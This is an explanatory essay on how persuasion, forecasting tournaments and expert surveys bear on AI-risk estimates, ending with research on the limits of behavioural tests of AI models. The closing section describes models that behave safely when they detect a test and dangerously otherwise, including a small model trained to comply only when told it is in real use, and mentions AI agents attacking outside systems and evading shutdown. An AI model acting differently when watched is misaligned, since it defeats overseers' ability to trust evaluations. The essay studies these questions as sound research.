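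This suggests that someone who has just read a persuasive case that AI is dangerous could, before settling on an estimate, explain in detail how the system might be dependable or how it might fail through some ordinary fault. Someone who has just read a reassuring case could explain how a dangerous system might pass its tests. A caricature of the other side's view would probably do little good, because people have to find the alternative plausible. Even when the exercise works, it only stops one explanation from having too much influence and doesn't show which explanation is right.

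### Polls about AI risk

Few studies have directly tested whether arguments about AI change people's estimates of the danger. One of them, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one argument that AI is risky, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

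In the main poll of 500 people, about 100 (20 per cent) raised their estimates, about 75 (15 per cent) lowered them, and the other 65 per cent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would still appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

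In an earlier poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Such a lopsided split would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimates had still called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, because estimates rose overall in later polls without counterarguments. This is plausible, though the polls may have differed in other ways.

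A commenter on the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but worried that the replies might reverse the change in people's estimates again. If they did, the estimates would depend mainly on which side's argument came last.

AI Impacts also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it came third from last at raising their estimates, so they may have been better at ignoring an irrelevant argument than their ratings suggest. However, each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine would have raised their estimates, so a few people answering differently could have changed the order.

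People also gave much lower estimates when they had to choose from buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons were for answers below 5 per cent. When they used a slider, they changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of the apparent changes of mind must therefore have been accidental. AI Impacts itself called the project "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

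The argument from expert opinion was the least successful at raising estimates. According to a commenter, the argument was that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent, so many participants were already more worried than those experts. It was sensible for them to lower their estimates, even though AI Impacts had intended the argument to support concern about AI. We therefore can't tell whether people understood an argument just from whether their estimates moved in the direction its author wanted.

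Arguments about ordinary human activities getting out of control, for example through catastrophic new tools, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as a capable agent with the wrong goals, which are closer to Carlsmith's, came next.

Campaigners want to know what will make people act, which is a slightly different question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who want to build public demand for stronger AI policy, suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

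Their results show how a campaign can find out in advance which message works best. Companies can test reassuring messages in the same way. A listener who hears only the winning message should treat its persuasiveness as weaker evidence that it is true, as with the speaker who could try ten arguments and present one. The results don't show that people think existential risk is improbable, since someone can believe in a danger and do nothing about it.

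### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results, so Soares was both one of the researchers and the speaker whose persuasiveness was at issue.

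About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 chose the same range again.

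| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had known nothing about the subject. The last row represents only ten self-described experts, two of whom moved down. Participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when the discussion could have affected what they counted as expertise.

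The survey doesn't show whether newcomers changed their views most because they learned the most or because they were the easiest to influence. Both explanations fit the result, because experts had probably already heard any good arguments and taken them into account, and they were more likely to notice bad ones.

Participants also became more confident in their estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the proportion who were very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 per cent. Those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that they had really updated their beliefs. But we have seen that merely explaining how an event might happen makes people more confident that it will. We would therefore expect confidence to rise whether participants had learned something or had just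 heard a vivid account of one possibility.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. It compares two hypotheses about the audience. Under the first, people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down. Under the second, their chance of going up was 29 in 35, the proportion who did. The second hypothesis has an advantage because the researchers took it from the data, but the answers still clearly shifted upwards. The ratio is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, though a reader used to seeing likelihood ratios applied to the danger itself could easily take it that way.

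We also can't tell what caused the shift, because there was no control group that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, or a talk by someone who thought the danger was small. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously, and that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People who came to hear an equally good speaker argue that AI is safe might have moved just as far the other way.

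### Persuasion by AI systems

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three much larger experiments, with control groups, on political persuasion by AI systems. They involved a total of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the models included several of the most advanced available in May 2025.

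A conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points compared with the control group, while a 200-word message from it moved them by 6.1. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers had models try eight ways of persuading people, including storytelling and appeals to their moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

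Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use facts and evidence, its accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they found would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

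One of their methods closely resembles the earlier case of a speaker who tries several arguments. At each turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. Participants, like the speaker's audience, never saw the rejected drafts. With freely available models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

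False claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly, rather than what persuades people. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information than when they told it simply to provide information. This was a weak test, since the proportion of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

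### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten British policy questions, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The participants they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

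| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

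McKenna's judgement that AI was about as persuasive as humans in many contexts no longer holds for written conversations with strangers. The result doesn't cover speech, meetings in person, or people who already know and trust each other.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did.

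Participants could hardly tell when they were being misinformed. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

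Hackenburg and Wagner's team can't say why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it. How much people should change their beliefs depends greatly on which explanation is right, especially if many of the claims rest on the same reason, as the ten essays about power do.

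The experiments did not test judgments about the danger of AI, so we should be careful about applying their results to that question. But they suggest how an unverifiable argument about AI could become more persuasive without becoming stronger. Someone could surround an untestable premise with dozens of accurate facts about what existing models have done and how fast they are improving. Fact-checkers would find nothing wrong, because they can't check the step from those models to future ones. The same technique would work for an argument that future models will be safe.

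Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only immediately after the event, so much of the change they measured may not have lasted either. But the effect may last longer in people who hear about AI risk every week.

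### Whether the new beliefs are better founded

Suppose two people in the Harvard audience both moved from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range. One had assumed that a dangerous system would fail its tests, and realised during the discussion that it might recognise the tests. The other was impressed by how certain Soares sounded. Only the first had found a reason to raise their estimate, but the survey would have recorded the same answers for both.

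When they moved from 50 to 70 per cent, their odds rose from 1:1 to about 2.3:1. If they were treating the event as evidence, they responded as though hearing a case this persuasive were about 2.3 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. A before-and-after survey can't show whether that figure is right, because it records only how people responded to the case they heard.

Researchers could use questions with known answers to estimate how much more often people are convinced by arguments for right answers than by arguments for wrong ones. Suppose they randomly assign speakers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each of a thousand questions, in front of an audience that doesn't know which answer is right. If 60 per cent of the arguments for right answers convince the audience, and 50 per cent of those for wrong answers do, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Someone who thought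 an answer was 50 per cent likely to be right, and then found an argument for it convincing, should raise that probability only to about 55 per cent. The researchers could also test whether people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have time to check the claims, or when they have to explain the other answer first.

The studies described here did not measure this ratio. Political questions like those in the large experiments seldom have answers that everyone accepts as correct, and nobody yet knows the right answer to the question that AI Impacts and Kestin and Soares asked. Checking individual facts doesn't solve this problem, because a speaker can use accurate facts to support a false conclusion. Even if a good experiment used questions with known answers, we could apply its results to AI risk only if people judge arguments on that subject about as well as on the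 others. They may well judge them worse, because they have never found out whether their earlier judgements about superhuman machines were right.

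## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, much longer than the one evening the Harvard audience spent on AI risk. Its 169 participants considered AI and other threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, recruited specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasting. It rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, so they had good reason to present their best case.

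Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved much after four months of discussion.

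Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts can't be shown wrong for decades. As evidence, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. But an unbiased forecaster who expects danger only from far more capable systems would do the same. Karger and colleagues also found that these proponents overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without bias.

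Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. A participant complained that team discussions had faded over the months. The institute therefore tried again with fewer people, more time and only one subject.

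### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith had worked, recommended or approved specialists in the concerned group.

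Sceptics read introductory material about AI risk and questioned experts in the field. Every two weeks, sceptics and concerned participants met in pairs by video call and tried to summarise each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

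| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The fall from 25 to 20 per cent is not good evidence that the sceptics' arguments worked. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

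To be coherent, a sceptic who holds the group's final median estimate of 0.12 per cent must be more than 99 per cent sure that the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent is wrong. By Ord and colleagues' formula, someone who gives a probability *p* to 20 per cent being the right estimate must put the danger at 0.2*p* or more, so an estimate of 0.12 per cent requires *p* to be no higher than 0.6 per cent. The concerned group can be much less sure that the sceptics are wrong. Someone who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right can still reach 20 per cent overall if their own reasoning points to about 40 per cent.

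Few of the sceptics sounded that sure. One said that long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable, and also called a 1 per cent risk high. If the forecasts are unreliable, only a reference class seems able to justify a number so close to zero, and people disagree about which one to use.

Single probabilities may be the wrong way to express AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about this risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It describes a die that is known to have a star on one side and may have stars on three others. We might answer 1/6 when asked how confident we are of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Similarly, sceptics and concerned participants may disagree partly because sceptics count only demonstrated dangers, while concerned participants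 also count those that nobody has ruled out.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run both projects, gives a more modest defence of the numbers. He argues that policymakers working on these risks already rely on unstated forecasts, and that writing the forecasts down lets everyone see where each group starts, even if both groups are wrong.

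### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, agreed about the near future but not about later decades, or differed in outlook in ways that had little to do with AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the first explanation. When they asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned participants thought commercial pressure would make developers careless.

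The concerned group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the report noticed that the sceptics' version of this list left that claim out. Both lists of the sceptics' arguments included the opposite claim, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. As we saw with the person who answers 50 per cent to everything, the choice between these two framings can change the answer enormously. So the sceptics may have missed an important argument, though the report quotes only one concerned participant making it.

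### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the disputed claim. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and events by 2030 would settle most of them. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. The researchers then ranked the questions by value of information, which here means how far a person should expect the answer to move their estimate. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions.

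| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Concerned | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the danger | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
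| Experts accept a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |

The first question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would reach that finding. It was among the best at bringing the groups together, but the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

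Arithmetic partly explains this. The median sceptic was 99 per cent sure that the answer would be no, which would leave their estimate at about 0.1 per cent. A yes would raise it to 1 per cent, multiplying the odds by ten. The sceptics therefore did regard a yes as strong evidence, but their prior odds were very low. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot coherently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent or higher, so the sceptics could not have thought any question likely to close much of the gap.

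Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably update because they assume somebody they trust has learned something important, not because they want to conform. That is reasonable, but experts changing their minds isn't itself an observation of AI. If the experts are also waiting for their peers to update, their estimates may not change for a long time.

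Participants could also agree on what event to look for and still disagree about what it meant. Asked whether an AI will resist being switched off, someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system defying governments, while someone who doesn't might picture a harmless technicality. Both could then accept that the event had happened and keep their own story. Something like this seems to have happened with instrumental goals. Both groups thought it important whether AI would tend to seek power, but at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of models pursuing such goals would have had no value of information for the median member of either group. One concerned participant said that such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to have demonstrated it.

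The detailed figures are unreliable. Concerned participants gave the METR finding a 40 per cent chance in a ten-minute forecast and 25 per cent in an hour-long one, although the question was worded almost identically. In a quick forecast, they said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the danger to 37 per cent. In the longer forecast on the same theme, they said such incidents would lower it to 17 per cent, perhaps because they thought a visible disaster would make people act. Each group had only 11 people, so Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably rank many of the questions.

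### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic thought there was a 30 per cent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low. The median concerned participant said 40 per cent. Both groups also expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned.

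They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed over how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Little of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88 per cent. If all the danger requires such AI, the sceptics' overall risk of 0.12 per cent implies a risk of about 0.13 per cent if it arrives, and the concerned group's 20 per cent implies about 23 per cent. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. But a sceptic who became certain that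 powerful AI would arrive by 2100 would move only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent, unless they also changed their mind about how dangerous it would be.

### Trust in long arguments

The fourth explanation is that the two groups differed in their general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Concerned participants were also more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics tended to doubt could help predict the future.

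Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One said it would be a real difference in outlook only if concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects; if they trusted them only about AI, it might be special pleading. Another thought the difference followed from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will occur, and the explanation will have steps. The institute does not know whether the difference would persist in other debates, or whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others.

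A third commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them. He said that if an argument can't persuade a group of clever people with excellent forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough.

The sceptics' refusal to change their views is stronger evidence against an argument if a good argument would usually have persuaded them. If a good argument would persuade them nine times out of ten, and a bad one only one time in twenty, their refusal divides the odds that the argument is good by 9.5. If a good argument would persuade them only one time in five, and a bad one still one time in twenty, their refusal divides the odds by less than 1.2. The 2022 tournament suggests that the second case is more realistic, since months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The concerned group also stayed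 far from the sceptics' view, so the commenter's test counts against the sceptics' arguments too. The commenter thought the cases differed because people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in its being important.

Scholars in other fields who worked with their opponents changed their minds more often than the participants in the AI project did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of these scholars said someone had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of them had run studies together and had results showing when each side's intuition held. The AI project's participants had only each other's arguments and forecasts.

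### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

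| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

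Each result favours the specialists by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than either group expected, and that one surprise probably affected several of the results, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, specialists more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect their own subject to change quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, their better forecasts about AI don't show that they understood it better.

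The institute also checked whether people who were accurate about the short term gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so their accuracy so far is little help in choosing between the two groups, though one group may still be more likely to be right about 2100.

One reason is that insight into sudden change did not help with most of the resolved questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends will continue. A forecaster can do well on such questions by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past, but that expectation would fail in the case of a catastrophe caused by AI.

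The forecasts tested how fast AI would improve, not whether powerful AI would be catastrophic. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI by 2100 and thought it would probably not be catastrophic. The surprises still matter somewhat to their view. If powerful AI comes sooner, there will be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, and sceptics who misjudged the pace of progress may also be wrong that AI will take four centuries to displace us.

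Even forecasters with outstanding records earned them over periods much shorter than 75 years. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a comparison of superforecasters with other participants in a forecasting competition, in which the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite a study that found experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. Nobody yet knows how accurate forecasts are over 75 years.

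### What experts believe and what they have read

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always switch them off. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself.

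The labels make the experts sound more divided than they were. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought that people generally overstated those risks, and someone can consistently believe both. About one in ten people replied to Field's emails, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

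Many experts didn't know the arguments well. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

This may be true of some people, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the 2023 project remained unconvinced even though they knew most of the case for concern.

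Field also gave each expert one of four texts to read, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past this part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

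The division between tools and agents also appears in spoken arguments. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used several language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral claims. It found no significant disagreement about moral values. Speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly because they made different causal assumptions about whether a complex system's behaviour comes from its design or emerges unintentionally. Barnett and colleagues and their commenter had the same disagreement about what training does to a network. The reasons people give on a podcast may not be what convinced them, and the guests are not a random sample.

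If the disagreement is mainly about causes, more discussion of values will not resolve it. Studies of how training shapes a model's behaviour might help, though the concerned group could still doubt that the results apply to much more capable systems.

### Newer panels and the fate of the 2023 cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One of its early results shows how easily readers can misunderstand a forecast. Panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute's report first presented this as an unqualified 23 per cent probability, and corrected the wording after criticism. The two are very different, because the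 average answer would also be 23 if every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and in that case all of them would expect most of the panel to choose another one.

The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters in May on questions about data series, and that one system now ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

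Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It considers the benchmark fundamentally flawed and says AI has not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. If the institute is right, even the forecasts of the group that expected the fastest progress were a year or two too late.

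One of the 2023 questions was about AI's forecasting skill. The median sceptic gave a 19 per cent chance of a positive answer by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 33 per cent. If the ForecastBench result meets the question's terms, each group's own answers imply that the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe should rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and the concerned group's from 21 to 26 per cent.

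The METR question is more important. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests seem relevant to it, but an attack alone would not settle it. An evaluator would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

The concerned group thought a positive answer 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, so a positive answer would also be a success for the concerned group. Suppose a sceptic's whole estimate of the danger comes from a 0.5 per cent chance that the concerned group's outlook is right. A positive answer, with a likelihood ratio of 25, would raise that chance to about 11 per cent. Since the concerned group would then put the danger at 25 per cent, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 2.8 per cent. The median sceptic expected to raise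 their estimate to only 1 per cent, which makes sense if being right about what AI can do by 2030 is only weak evidence of being right about 2100.

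## Rival explanations of the behaviour of AI systems

The participants in the 2023 project could only wait to see which of their short-term forecasts came true. Researchers who study existing models can instead change a model's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes as one explanation implies. This has sometimes allowed them to separate two explanations, but there is a limit to what behavioural tests can show alone.

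### What a finite set of tests can establish

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what we can infer about a model from its behaviour in tests. He represents each hypothesis about the model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. A policy can depend on the conversation so far and on a signal, meaning anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested. The format of a request might be enough, even if nothing announces the test.

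His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on the signal.
- At least two policies agree in every tested conversation but differ elsewhere.

So no test of behaviour in that set can distinguish those two policies. The probability of a test result depends on the signal, the tester's questions and the model's answers. The signal and the questions are the same under both policies, and the answers have the same probabilities because the policies behave identically in that set. The likelihood ratio for every possible result is therefore 1.

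The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that two policies agree in every test. Given that assumption, it is hardly surprising that the tests can't separate them. We can always describe such a pair on paper, as Kukla did for scientific theories, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training is likely to produce the dangerous policy. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and that he does not claim that a compliant model is deceptive.

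The assumption is also more demanding than it looks, because the policies must agree for every signal a test might give. If a strategic model sometimes fails to recognise a test and misbehaves, its policy differs from the dependable one during tests, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails are always present in tests but only half the time in real use. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the robust agent failed in 0.009 per cent of tests and the conditional agent in 0.008 per cent. In real use, the robust agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the conditional agent 48 per cent. More tests with guardrails would not have helped, but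 the conditional agent must have failed nearly every time they were missing, so a single test without them would probably have exposed it.

He also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. Let *I* be the information that the signal carries about which setting the model is in, on a scale where a signal that always gives the answer away scores about 0.69. Let *V* be the largest difference between the settings in the probability of any kind of action. Then:

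*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If the signal reveals nothing, the model must behave the same way in both settings. If *I* is 0.005, the probability that it misbehaves can differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would require an *I* of 0.00005. Current tests probably reveal far more than either figure allows. A model that scored 0.89 at sorting transcripts in EvalDetectBench could, with a suitable cut-off, label tests as tests at least 53 percentage points more often than it labelled real sessions as tests.

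Santos-Grueiro concludes that ordinary training methods don't reliably exclude policies with two modes, contrary to the hope that training rarely produces such policies because it favours simple ones. He trained a small language model on about 1,500 examples to give the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was in real use. The model then gave the right label for every new request.

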